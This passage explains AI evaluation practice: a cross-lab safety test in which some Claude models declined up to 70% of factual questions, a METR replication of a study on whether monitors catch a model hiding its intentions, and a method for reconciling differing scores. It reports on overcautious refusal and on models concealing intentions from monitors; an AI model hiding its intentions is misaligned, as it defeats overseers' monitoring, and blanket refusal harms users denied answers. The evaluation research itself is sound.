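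In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, with some outside safeguards relaxed, and published the results in August. OpenAI cautioned that the comparison was not exact, because each company had different access to the other's models and knew its own much better, which is another case of unequal elicitation. In OpenAI's tests for invented facts, Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined less often and made more mistakes. Which company's models did better on these tests depends on how refusals are scored.

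Another kind of check applies an old method to new models. In August 2025, two METR researchers repeated a Google DeepMind study of whether monitors can catch a model hiding its intentions, and found evidence that monitoring also works on other companies' models. This makes the original conclusion more general. A different result would have been hard to interpret, because either the models or the new team's version of the method could have caused it.

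When two organisations get different scores for the same model, they can use METR's four-way comparison to find out why. Suppose one evaluator reports 25% for Model A on the office network and another reports 45%. Each can run both harnesses on its own copy of the network. If the higher score appears wherever the second harness runs, the harness is the cause. If it appears only on the second evaluator's network, with either harness, the two copies differ. Before starting new runs, the evaluators should exchange transcripts of a few attempts, which may reveal a simple cause, such as a third machine that takes too long to start.
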